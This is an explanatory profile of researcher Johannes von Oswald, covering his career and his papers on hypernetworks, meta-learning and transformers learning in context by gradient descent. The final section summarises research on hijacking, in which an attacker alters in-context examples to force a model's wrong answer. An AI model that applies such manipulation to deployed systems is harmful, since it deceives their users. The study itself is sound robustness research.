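# Johannes von Oswald: his research career at ETH Zurich and Google

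## Education, posts and collaborators

Johannes von Oswald is a machine-learning researcher at Google in Zurich, where he works in Paradigms of Intelligence, a basic-research team. He studied mathematics before earning his doctorate at ETH Zurich. His best-known result concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023), he and six co-authors showed that small transformers can learn from examples in their input by a process equivalent to gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks.

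### Four basic concepts

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Gradient descent improves the network by repeatedly changing the weights in small steps that lower its error. Each step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L(w) is the error, ∇L(w) is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η is the step size. For example, suppose a model predicts y as w times x and has one example to learn from, x = 2 and y = 6. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and y, the gradient at w = 1 is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to 1.8 and the second to 2.28. Further steps bring w closer to 3, the correct value.

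Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. In the inner loop, the system learns a single task in the ordinary way, taking a few gradient steps from its starting weights on that task's examples. The outer loop tests the adapted weights on other examples of the same task, then adjusts the starting weights so that later inner loops end with a lower error. In *Learning where to learn*, von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues (2021) also used the outer loop to select which weights the inner loop may change.

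A transformer represents each element of a sequence, such as a word or piece of a word in a text, as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. An attention layer compares each position with other positions and combines information from them, giving the most weight to the best matches. Small feed-forward networks between the attention layers then process each position separately.

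In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Given several English words with their French translations, then one more English word, a language model will usually supply the French. This seems odd at first, since gradient descent works by changing weights. Von Oswald and his co-authors wrote in the abstract of their 2023 paper, which appears in Google Research's *Johannes von Oswald* profile, that the mechanism "remains mostly an intuition". They treated in-context learning as meta-learning, in which training the transformer is the outer loop and the inner loop runs in the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output.

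### From mathematics to Google

The dates of von Oswald's career come from the CV on his website. He studied mathematics at the Technical University of Berlin from 2011 to 2014, with a minor in physics, and wrote his bachelor's thesis on the N-body problem (how several masses move under one another's gravity). He then took a master's in mathematics at the Technical University of Munich from 2014 to 2017, with a minor in computer science, and wrote his thesis, *Bayesian Optimal Flow Prediction with Neural Networks*, under Daniel Cremers. During his Munich years he also spent a term in Hong Kong, and in the summer of 2016 he worked on object recognition at ETH Zurich, in Marc Pollefeys's Institute for Visual Computing.

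He returned to ETH Zurich as a doctoral student in 2018 and stayed until 2023, with Angelika Steger and João Sacramento as his advisers. A Swiss Data Science Center fellowship worth about 200,000 Swiss francs paid his salary for four years from 2019.

The documents give two institutes for him in those years. ETH Zurich catalogues the doctorate under Steger's group at the Institute of Theoretical Computer Science, part of the computer science department. The 2021 paper lists him, Sacramento and four other authors at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which belongs to both the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. His teaching has a similar split. He assisted in a course on learning in artificial and biological neuronal networks from 2019 to 2021, and in courses on algorithms in 2022 and 2023. His CV lists theoretical computer science for the whole period, so he is most safely described as a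 doctoral student in that field who also published from neuroinformatics, rather than as someone who moved from one institute to the other.

In the autumn of 2022 he was a research student at Google in Zurich under Alexander Mordvintsev, and that December he presented the gradient-descent result in a talk to Google DeepMind. In the summer of 2023 he was an intern at Google in Seattle under Max Vladymyrov. Both supervisors are co-authors of the gradient-descent paper, so the work he is known for came out of both his doctorate and his time at Google. Google Research hired him in Zurich as a research scientist later in 2023.

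According to his CV, von Oswald has been a senior research scientist since 2025. His homepage, where the latest news item is from May 2026, still describes him as a research scientist. That description is probably out of date, since the CV is specific about the change. Google Research still listed him among its researchers in November 2026, without a job title. His interests there include neural network architectures, learning algorithms, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. He was also an area chair for NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, where he oversaw other researchers' reviews.

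### The thesis

He defended his thesis in December 2023, and ETH Zurich published it on 25 March 2024, so catalogues date it to 2024. The thesis, *Interpretability of Learning Algorithms Encoded in Deep Neural Networks* (von Oswald, 2024), is 156 pages long. The university's record lists Steger, Sacramento, Razvan Pascanu and Guillaume Lajoie as supervisors.

The title reflects a change of direction during the doctorate. His early papers proposed learning methods. *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (2020), for example, used one neural network to produce the weights of another, so that a system could learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Interpretability research instead involves working out what an already trained network computes. In the title, an "encoded" learning algorithm is one that arose in the network's weights through training and that researchers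 then have to find there, since nobody wrote it down.

Still, his work on transformers was closer to his earlier research than the new vocabulary suggests. He was looking for a learning procedure inside the transformer, and he knew what an inner loop of gradient descent looks like because he had spent several years building such loops. By the month of his defence he was using the new label in public, speaking at the Alignment Workshop in New Orleans on "Mechanistic Interpretability of in-context learning".

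### The Paradigms of Intelligence team

At Google, von Oswald works on the Paradigms of Intelligence (Pi) team, which Blaise Agüera y Arcas created. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and chief technology officer of its Technology & Society division. According to his Google Research profile, the team's basic research covers the theory behind neural computation, along with evolution, social behaviour, artificial life and active inference. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that organisms act to keep their predictions and sensations consistent. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial media.

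Google Research does not give a founding date for the team. It existed before September 2025, because The Transmitter's profile of Blaise Agüera y Arcas names him as its founder and describes a book due that month as forthcoming. It is unclear whether von Oswald was already on the team when he became a research scientist in 2023, as his CV lists his employer for that period only as Google Research.

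In an interview with the Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, Agüera y Arcas described an experiment that illustrates the team's range. The researchers fill a virtual soup with a thousand or more tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. They repeatedly draw two tapes at random, join them end to end and run the result as a program that can rewrite the tapes themselves. The program runs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions. Nothing in the set-up rewards copying, yet programs that copy themselves tended to appear in most of the simple languages the team tried.

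These interests are far from language models, but the interview helps to explain why the team also employs someone who studies how transformers work internally. Agüera y Arcas compared present-day AI to the age of steam engines before statistical physics, when engineers could build the machines but lacked the theory. He rejected the idea that growing transformers will solve every problem, and gave memory as an example. Models can now hold a text about as long as *The Lord of the Rings* in their input, but in his view this has not given them a long-term memory. He also saw nothing special in the transformer except that it is well suited to training on many processors at once, and he thought that other kinds of network would work in much the same way at sufficient scale. Von Oswald's later work on MesaNet, an alternative to the transformer for language modelling, is consistent with that view.

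The Pi team was active throughout 2026. Mila's *Blake Richards* profile lists Richards, whose work spans neuroscience and AI, as a research scientist manager at Pi and a professor at McGill University. In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence may arrive as a society of cooperating agents rather than a single mind. Benjamin Bratton signed the essay as a visiting researcher at Pi.

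Agüera y Arcas pursued the same theme that year in more technical papers with several people from von Oswald's Zurich circle. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), whose authors include Sacramento, Steger, Lajoie and Seijin Kobayashi, reports that AI agents in simplified social dilemmas settle into stable cooperation where classical game theory predicts that both sides will defect. It proposes that they cooperate because each agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about what a similar partner will do.

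### Collaborators

Sacramento has been von Oswald's most constant collaborator, first as his doctoral adviser and now as a colleague in Pi. Sacramento came to machine learning from neuroscience. In May 2018, when he was at the University of Bern, he gave a talk in Oxford on how circuits in the cortex might carry out backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network, according to OxTalks' *João Sacramento* listing. By April 2022 he was at ETH Zurich, and OxTalks announced him as a speaker on biologically plausible meta-learning. He co-authored at least seven of the ten papers that von Oswald selects for his CV, including the 2020 hypernetwork paper, *A contrastive rule for meta-learning* (2022), the gradient-descent paper and *MesaNet* (2025).

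Kobayashi also co-wrote seven of the ten papers. He was a co-author of *Learning where to learn* in 2021 and has worked with von Oswald on most of his subjects since, including one that the others did not work on. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024), by Kobayashi, Yassir Akram and von Oswald, is about a routine training penalty on large weights. They found that the penalty simplifies the matrices inside attention layers, and that this can make a language model worse.

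Steger is a mathematician and computer scientist at ETH Zurich whose fields include graph theory and randomized algorithms, which make some of their choices by chance. Her influence shows in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2025), which she wrote with von Oswald, Kobayashi and Akram. They trained transformers to use random numbers, and one of their test problems, graph colouring, belongs to graph theory. She and von Oswald also wrote *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (2024), with co-authors including Sacramento, Kobayashi and Pascanu, according to ML Anthology's *Sacramento, João* entry.

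Pascanu supervised von Oswald's thesis and worked with him on *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023) and *MesaNet*. Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained model runs an optimization process that arose from training and that nobody programmed. ML Anthology also lists Pascanu with Sacramento and Kobayashi on *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2025), which von Oswald did not co-write. The paper connects transformers to hypernetworks, the subject of his early doctoral work in Zurich.

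His work with his two Google supervisors is narrower and focuses on the mechanism of in-context learning. Mordvintsev co-wrote the gradient-descent paper with him, and Vladymyrov co-wrote both that paper and the mesa-optimization paper.

Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper and *MesaNet*. Before founding Pi, he invented federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their users' private data in one place. He and von Oswald also worked together on *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2025), which is about agents that take into account that other agents are learning too. Sacramento, Kobayashi and Nino Scherrer also worked on the paper.

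The mesa-optimization paper was Scherrer's first with von Oswald, and the two are joint first authors on *MesaNet*. They also host student researchers together at Google, including Marwa Abdulhai, who joined in October 2025 to work on what von Oswald calls dynamic evaluations.

Some of his collaborators began as his students. Maximilian Schlegel wrote a bachelor's thesis under him, *Transformers solve linear autoregressive tasks by gradient descent*, and became joint first author of the mesa-optimization paper. Oliver Sieberling and Yanick Schimpf did a deep-learning project with him and are co-authors on *MesaNet*.

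## Doctoral research on meta-learning and continual learning, 2018 to 2022

Von Oswald's doctoral papers addressed two weaknesses of neural networks. Networks usually need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and they tend to forget a first task when they learn a second, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Gradient descent adjusts those weights for the current examples alone, so nothing protects the old task.

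One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes stored examples from old tasks with the new ones. It works, but the stored data grows with every task, and continual learning is meant for situations in which the old data is gone. Other methods, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), estimate how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalize changes to the important ones. With these methods, a single set of weights has to be a compromise between all the tasks.

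### Continual learning with hypernetworks

Von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019) offered a way around that compromise in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020. Their hypernetwork supplies the weights of a second network, called the target network. Hypernetworks already existed, and Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) credit the term to David Ha and his co-authors in *A brief review of hypernetworks in deep learning*. Von Oswald and his colleagues added a simple way to make a hypernetwork retain many tasks.

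Each task gets an embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies it (24 numbers in the ten-task digit test below). The hypernetwork turns the embedding into a full set of weights, which the target network uses to classify images. Training adjusts the hypernetwork and the current task's embedding, not the target network directly, until the generated weights work well on the current task.

To go back to an old task, one feeds in its saved embedding. That only recovers the old weights if the hypernetwork has not drifted in the meantime, so the loss contains a penalty on drift. While the system learns task T, the loss is

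L_total = L_task + β/(T − 1) × Σₜ ‖f(eₜ, Θ*) − f(eₜ, Θ + ΔΘ)‖²

where the sum runs over the T − 1 earlier tasks. L_task is the error on the new task, f is the hypernetwork and eₜ is the embedding of old task t. Θ* is a copy of the hypernetwork's weights from just before task T began, and Θ is their current value. ΔΘ is the step that would best serve the new task alone, so the penalty measures drift one step ahead, a refinement that added only a little accuracy. The number β sets how strongly the penalty protects old tasks.

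The penalty needs no old images. Rehearsal has to preserve a network's answers on thousands of images per task, whereas the penalty only has to preserve the one set of weights that the hypernetwork produces from each task's embedding. Von Oswald and his co-authors checked this explanation by switching the penalty off. The hypernetwork then forgot much faster than an ordinary network, and its accuracy fell almost at once to the level of guessing. So hypernetworks aren't naturally resistant to forgetting, and the protection comes from the penalty.

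The hypernetwork produces the target network's weights in chunks, because a hypernetwork that produced millions of weights at once would be enormous. A second learned embedding specifies which chunk to produce. In the ten-task digit test, the hypernetwork had about 2.03 million parameters, slightly fewer than the target network's 2.13 million, so extra size does not explain the results.

Most of the tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST makes ten tasks by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order each time. Split MNIST makes five tasks, each with two of the ten digits. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent that von Oswald and colleagues reported after the last task. They took the figures for the three rival methods from an earlier comparison by Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias. Generative replay trains an additional network to imitate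 old images and rehearses on the imitations. In the last column, a hypernetwork protects that image generator from forgetting.

| Test | EWC | SI | Generative replay | Hypernetwork | Hypernetwork with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted, task known | 95.96 | 94.75 | 97.51 | 97.57 | 97.87 |
| Permuted, task unknown | 33.88 | 29.31 | 96.38 | 91.75 | 97.76 |
| Split, task known | 99.12 | 99.09 | 99.61 | 99.79 | 99.83 |
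| Split, task unknown | 19.96 | 19.99 | 91.79 | 69.48 | 95.30 |

When the system is told which task an image belongs to, all the methods do well and differ little. When it has to infer the task, EWC and SI do very badly. They score 20% on split MNIST, about what a network would score if it could recognize only the last two digits it learned. The plain hypernetwork tries every saved embedding and keeps the most confident prediction. It scores much higher than EWC and SI but well below generative replay on split MNIST. The best scores in this harder setting therefore depend on replay as well as on the hypernetwork.

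Longer task sequences test memory better. When the system was told which task it faced, its accuracy averaged 96.12% measured directly after each task and 96.18% after all 100 permuted tasks, so it had forgotten essentially nothing. With 250 tasks, average accuracy fell from 95.54% to 94.19%. In that run, the authors computed the penalty on at most 32 randomly chosen old tasks at each step, which keeps the computation per step from growing with the number of tasks.

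The results were mixed against some other methods. On ten permuted tasks, a method called hard attention to the task, which reserves parts of the network for each task, did slightly better than the hypernetwork with a large target network (98.6% against 98.06%) and clearly worse with a small one (91.6% against 95.92%). On CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, the hypernetwork nearly eliminated forgetting in a standard image network, and learning earlier tasks helped with later ones. With a shallower network it reached 71.29%, a little below the 73.85% that synaptic intelligence reached.

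The authors acknowledged that their method needs to be given the boundaries between tasks. The penalty also holds old solutions in place, so later learning can hardly improve them. ML Anthology lists two more papers on continual learning from 2021 by von Oswald, Christian Henning and others, one of them on recurrent networks.

### Learning where to learn

*Learning where to learn* (NeurIPS 2021), by von Oswald and colleagues, addressed both weaknesses by letting training decide which weights may change. It built on MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a well-known method in which the outer loop adjusts only the starting weights. A later study of MAML had found that it works almost as well when only the last layer adapts. This suggested that much of the inner loop's activity was unnecessary, and raised the question of whether a system could learn which parts to freeze.

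Their method, sparse-MAML, gives every weight an extra number m. The inner-loop update is

φ ← φ − α (1[m ≥ 0] ∘ ∇L_in(φ))

where φ is the weights, α is the step size, L_in is the error on the task's training examples and ∘ means multiplication weight by weight. The mask 1[m ≥ 0] equals 1 for a weight whose m is zero or more, and that weight learns normally. It equals 0 for a weight whose m is negative, and that weight stays frozen throughout the inner loop.

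After the inner loop, the outer loop measures the error L_out on other examples from the same task and updates m:

m ← m + αγ × average over tasks of (∇L_out ∘ Σ ∇L_in)

Here γ is the step size for the mask, and the sum is over the gradients from all the inner-loop steps. Suppose that for one weight the inner gradients add up to −3 and the outer gradient is +2. The training examples pushed this weight up, but a lower value would have done better on the other examples. The product is −6, so m falls. If this keeps happening across tasks, m drops below zero and the weight freezes. When the two gradients have the same sign, m rises, and a frozen weight can start learning again.

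This update relies on two shortcuts. The mask jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful gradient, and the authors treated it as a straight line when computing gradients. They also dropped all second derivatives, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training.

Many weights became frozen during training, although the loss does not reward freezing. The authors trained a small image network on miniImageNet, a standard test of learning from few examples, with about half of the weights frozen at the start. By the end, about 75% were frozen when tasks had five examples per class, and 79% when they had one. The layers closest to the image froze most, while later layers stayed flexible. The results below are percentage accuracies for telling five new classes apart, where guessing would score 20. The MAML figures are for its first-order version, which also ignores second derivatives to reduce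 computation.

| Method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, all weights adapt | 48.07 | 63.15 |
| ANIL, only the last layer adapts | 46.70 | 61.50 |
| BOIL, all but the last layer adapt | 49.61 | 66.45 |
| Sparse-MAML, learned mask | 50.35 | 67.03 |

The learned mask beat both hand-made schemes, though BOIL came close. Von Oswald and his co-authors then tested networks trained on miniImageNet on other kinds of pictures. With five examples per class, sparse-MAML reached 52.63% accuracy on car models, against 50.64% for BOIL and 44.56% for MAML. On bird species, BOIL was slightly ahead of sparse-MAML, at 60.92% against 60.58%, but adding noise when training the mask raised sparse-MAML to 62.02%. In a larger network, the simple mask barely helped on miniImageNet (70.02% against 69.36% for MAML). Replacing it with learned step sizes that could shrink to zero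 raised accuracy to 73.01%.

For continual learning, the authors added the mask to La-MAML, an existing method that keeps a small buffer of past examples and uses them in the outer loop. The network received each image once, with no indication of which task it came from. Final accuracy on rotated digits hardly changed, at 77.77% compared with 77.42% for La-MAML. It rose from 74.34% to 76.88% on permuted digits, and from 48.46% to 50.81% on a longer permuted sequence. Plain gradient descent reached 53.38%, 55.42% and 32.62% on the same three tests. On both permuted tests, the masked version forgot slightly more than La-MAML did, so its higher final accuracy came from learning the tasks better initially.

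The pattern of freezing was also reversed in continual learning, where the layers nearest the output froze most. This is presumably because scrambled or rotated digits need new low-level processing while the high-level categories stay the same. Freezing faded away in larger networks, which is consistent with the idea that it keeps tasks from interfering with each other when capacity is limited.

The authors cautioned that both shortcuts are poorly understood, so the method could fail unexpectedly outside these experiments. They said it is probably unsuitable for long inner loops and expected difficulty scaling it to more complex networks.

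### Late-phase weights

A smaller idea from the same period concerns ordinary training on a single task. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks usually improves accuracy, but it multiplies the computation required. In *Neural networks with late-phase weights* (2020), von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues looked for a way to get part of the benefit with less computation. Late in training, they made ten copies of a small subset of the weights, typically the ones that rescale the signals between layers. They trained the copies on different batches of data while sharing all the other weights, then averaged the copies to produce a single network.

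This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, from 81.35% to 82.87% with almost no extra computing resources. Ten separate networks reached 84.09%, a remaining gap that the authors acknowledged. Copies that start close together probably can't become as different from one another as networks trained from scratch.

### Neuroscience and the contrastive rule

These three papers use neuroscience mainly to interpret finished methods. The hypernetwork paper compares the task embedding to a context signal that higher brain areas send to the cortex to switch between tasks. The authors called this speculative and acknowledged that a brain could hardly rewire a whole area on demand, so they suggested that a biological version would send a few modulating signals instead of a full set of weights. The late-phase paper likens its final averaging to synaptic consolidation, in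 which fast changes at the connections between neurons become lasting memory. *Learning where to learn* argues that changing synapses uses energy, which creates evolutionary pressure to change few of them.

In the fourth paper, *A contrastive rule for meta-learning* (2021), Zucchet, von Oswald and colleagues asked how an animal's brain could get better at learning. The standard way to train an outer loop is to trace the whole inner loop backwards, step by step. This is implausible in a brain, because a synapse would have to replay its own history in reverse and know the state of every other synapse. Their rule instead runs the learning process forwards twice. The first run minimizes the ordinary error L_learn. The second minimizes L_learn + βL_eval, where L_eval is the error on new examples and β is a small number, so it ends at slightly better weights. The difference between the two end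 points, divided by β, is used to adjust the outer loop.

In one of their models, each synapse has a weight and a slower internal state that pulls on the weight. The rule moves the slow state towards the end point of the second run, using only information available at that synapse. The other model follows the suggestion from the hypernetwork paper. Its synapses stay fixed while it learns a new task, and only each neuron's gain and threshold change. This model scored 49.80% on miniImageNet with one example per class, about the same as the full version of MAML at 48.70%. Von Oswald later described in-context learning in transformers in similar terms.

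Zucchet and colleagues conjectured that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, signals the switch between the two runs and supplies the second problem, perhaps during sleep. They said this idea needs more evidence and that a synapse would need complex machinery to store the results of both runs.

### Hypernetworks in 2026

The benchmarks in these papers are now dated, but hypernetworks have become an active research topic for language models. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the weights of an otherwise frozen language model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its input. The method uses the same principle as the 2019 work, with a text in place of the task embedding. Producing an adapter instead of a full set of weights also eases the problem of scale,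 which Chauhan and colleagues had named as a main obstacle for hypernetworks.

The largest example so far is *Internalizer* (2026), which generates adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any earlier target. With an adapter, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in unfamiliar documents, about 22 percentage points more than without one. Its developers call it a basis to build on and have not yet measured how much the adapters help in real tasks. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) lists similar research on image editing, video and code, and *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to let an AI agent update its weights in response to spoken or written feedback. All of this work is still at the research stage.

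Continual learning has also become a problem again. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that a separate adapter for every document becomes unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They combine the hypernetwork's intermediate results for several documents and turn them into one adapter of fixed size, which works better than merging the finished adapters.

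## How transformers can learn by gradient descent from their input

In December 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues released *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2023. They proposed that a transformer can use the examples in its input as a small training set. Each layer then performs the equivalent of one gradient step, so the prediction improves from layer to layer.

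### One gradient step in one attention layer

The simplest case is linear regression. The input contains N pairs, each with an input x and a target y, followed by a query, which is an x without its target. A linear model predicts y as Wx. Its squared-error loss on the examples is

L(W) = 1/(2N) × Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η (the step size) changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) × Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

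Each example therefore contributes its prediction error multiplied by its input. (The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and makes no difference when x is a single number.)

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, W starts at 0 and η is 0.2. The pairs follow y = 2x, so the true answer is 6. The errors are −2 and −4, and the sum is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. Multiplying by −0.2/2 gives ΔW = 1, so after one step W is 1 and the prediction is 3. The errors are now −1 and −2, so the sum is −5. The second step adds 0.5 to W and raises the prediction to 4.5.

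An attention layer can make the same first prediction without ever calculating W, by weighting each example's contribution by its match with the query. A standard transformer first passes these match scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. Linear self-attention leaves this out. If the score is the product of the two inputs and the contribution is the target, the layer computes

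prediction = (η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query)

In the example, this is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The results agree because both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight and then applies it to the query, while attention compares each example with the query and then adds up the results.

To take a second step, the model needs to know what the first one achieved. The layer handles this by changing the data. It subtracts from every target the part that the new weight already explains, so the next layer can repeat the same calculation on what is left:

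| | First pair | Second pair | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) |

The layer subtracts at every position, so the query's prediction builds up with a minus sign. Multiplying it by −1 at the end gives 3 after one layer and 4.5 after two, as before.

The construction builds on older research. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with "fast weights", which change with each new input, and in 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that linear self-attention is equivalent to such a network. Von Oswald and his co-authors also credit parallel work by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, which proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent on linear models and compute the exact regression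 solution. That paper's construction uses several layers for a single gradient step, while von Oswald's needs only one, so his team could check whether training produces the same weights.

### Comparing trained and constructed weights

The researchers trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks, most with ten examples of ten input numbers each. For comparison, they built a second layer by hand from the formula and tuned its learning rate. On 10,000 validation tasks, the two layers made almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query.

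Systems that agree in this way can still work differently inside, so the team also compared the weights. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones. A third layer, with weights halfway between the two sets, had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers.

They then tested the trained layer and gradient descent on inputs from outside the training range. Both had quickly rising errors, and gradient descent's learning rate was now too large. This is strong evidence that the layer had learned a gradient step, since a different method with the same accuracy in training would probably have failed differently.

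Deeper models did better than the theory required. Transformers with two or five linear attention layers beat two or five steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour instead matched a variant that the authors named GD++, which transforms the inputs before each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here X is the table of all example inputs, I leaves x unchanged and γ is a small number that the researchers tuned. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, because a step that is safe in the steep directions is too small for the shallow ones. GD++ reduces the difference by changing a steepness of λ to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.05, for example, steepnesses of 1 and 9 become about 0.9 and 2.7, so the ratio between them falls from 9 to about 3.

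The match was less exact in models closer to the ones people use. With five separate layers, the team could no longer average the trained and constructed weights without raising the loss. A single softmax layer with one attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) could not match a gradient step. With two heads it came close, because the heads partly cancelled the distortion from the softmax. The basic construction also assumes that each x and its y arrive together at one position. When the team put them at separate positions, a two-layer model used its first layer to join them, leaving only one layer for a gradient step.

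Mathematicians soon confirmed the simplest case, a single linear attention layer. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training such a layer from a suitable starting point reaches the lowest possible loss. According to *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, the best such layer performs one gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), by Ahn and colleagues, extends the analysis to gradient steps that training has adapted to the typical shape of the data.

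### Learning from next-token prediction

The researchers had trained the models in these experiments on the same kind of task they used to test them. Language models learn to predict the next token, and their in-context learning is a by-product. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues studied a setup closer to that of language models in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024).

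Von Oswald and his colleagues trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences from artificial dynamical systems. In the basic version, a matrix W* turns each state into the next one, with a little noise. Every sequence had a new random W*, so a model had to estimate it from the sequence so far instead of memorizing it. In other versions, part of the state was hidden or the system was nonlinear.

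Gradient descent needs pairs of inputs and targets, which a plain sequence does not supply. The trained models created these pairs in their first attention layer, which copied the previous element into the current position, so that each position held an element and its successor. Von Oswald and his colleagues call this token binding. They detected it with linear probes, simple models trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. At position 50, a probe could recover element 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output, while older elements were much harder to recover. When part of the state of the system generating the sequence was hidden, the layer stored several earlier elements, as the theory predicts, because a single observation is then not enough to predict the next one well.

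Given such pairs directly, a single linear attention layer again learned almost exactly one gradient step. Six-layer models were harder to interpret. Their weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy, but even this reduced version did not correspond neatly to a known algorithm, so the team used probes again. The deeper the layer, the more accurately the probes could recover the next element from its activations, and also a version of the input corrected for uneven steepness, as in GD++. This is weaker evidence than matching weights, because a probe can find information that the model does not use.

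Standard transformers, with softmax and feed-forward networks, gave similar probe results. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer model fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformer. A two-layer model containing the Mesa layer, which the paper introduced, achieved the best results.

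The models could also use what they had learned to solve regression tasks, which they had not been trained on, when the examples were given as a plain sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Their error rose briefly, then fell as they received more examples. Language models sometimes show the same initial rise, known as early ascent. Token binding caused it here, because it joins every pair of neighbouring tokens and so also links y₁ to the unrelated x₂. Training a separator token to go between the examples reduced the problem.

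### Objections and replies

The main dispute is over how much of this applies to real language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent. They argue that this says little about models trained on ordinary text, and they gave four kinds of evidence from such models:

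- **Weights.** In the 2023 construction, nearly all entries of some matrices are zero. A model the size of LLaMA-7B would need more than 99.99% zeros there, and its actual weights are far from that.
- **Training.** In the language model GPT-J, in-context learning stayed about equally good over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing. The ability therefore can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.
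- **Order.** Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in their input.
- **Outputs.** The researchers gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in its input, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples by gradient descent. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the two methods favoured different words. On a news classification test, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

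The first two points are the easiest to answer. "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" noted that its construction isn't unique, since only the products of certain matrices have to match, and many different weights give the same products. "Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers" suggests a partial answer on order, although von Oswald and his colleagues did not offer it as one. A model that binds neighbouring elements will form different accidental links when the examples are reordered. As for outputs, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, whereas the hypothesis concerns a small model inside the activations. They acknowledged that they could not search for every possible inner model.

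These replies leave the hypothesis possible but don't show that it is true of language models. Von Oswald and his co-authors had warned in 2023 that their findings might "only explain a limited part of a complex process". But their hypothesis in the same paper covers transformers trained on sequence prediction in general, far more than they tested.

Von Oswald later co-wrote a paper with evidence against a broad reading of his own result. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* studies hijacking, in which an attacker alters examples in the input to force a particular wrong answer (Anwar, von Oswald, David Krueger and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal TMLR in 2025). If two models use the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should usually work on the other.

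They proved that altering a single example is enough to hijack a linear attention layer, because one gradient step cannot ignore outliers. The same attacks disturbed larger transformers, built like the language model GPT-2, but did not produce the attacker's intended answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between these transformers and ordinary least squares, the exact solution to the regression problem. The comparison with least squares matters more for deep models, because many gradient steps lead towards that solution. Among transformers of the same design trained from different random starting points, attacks transferred easily between small models but poorly between large ones, which suggests that the large ones had learned different algorithms. The researchers cautioned that they had compared only behaviour, and that the differences might come from variations on one underlying algorithm.

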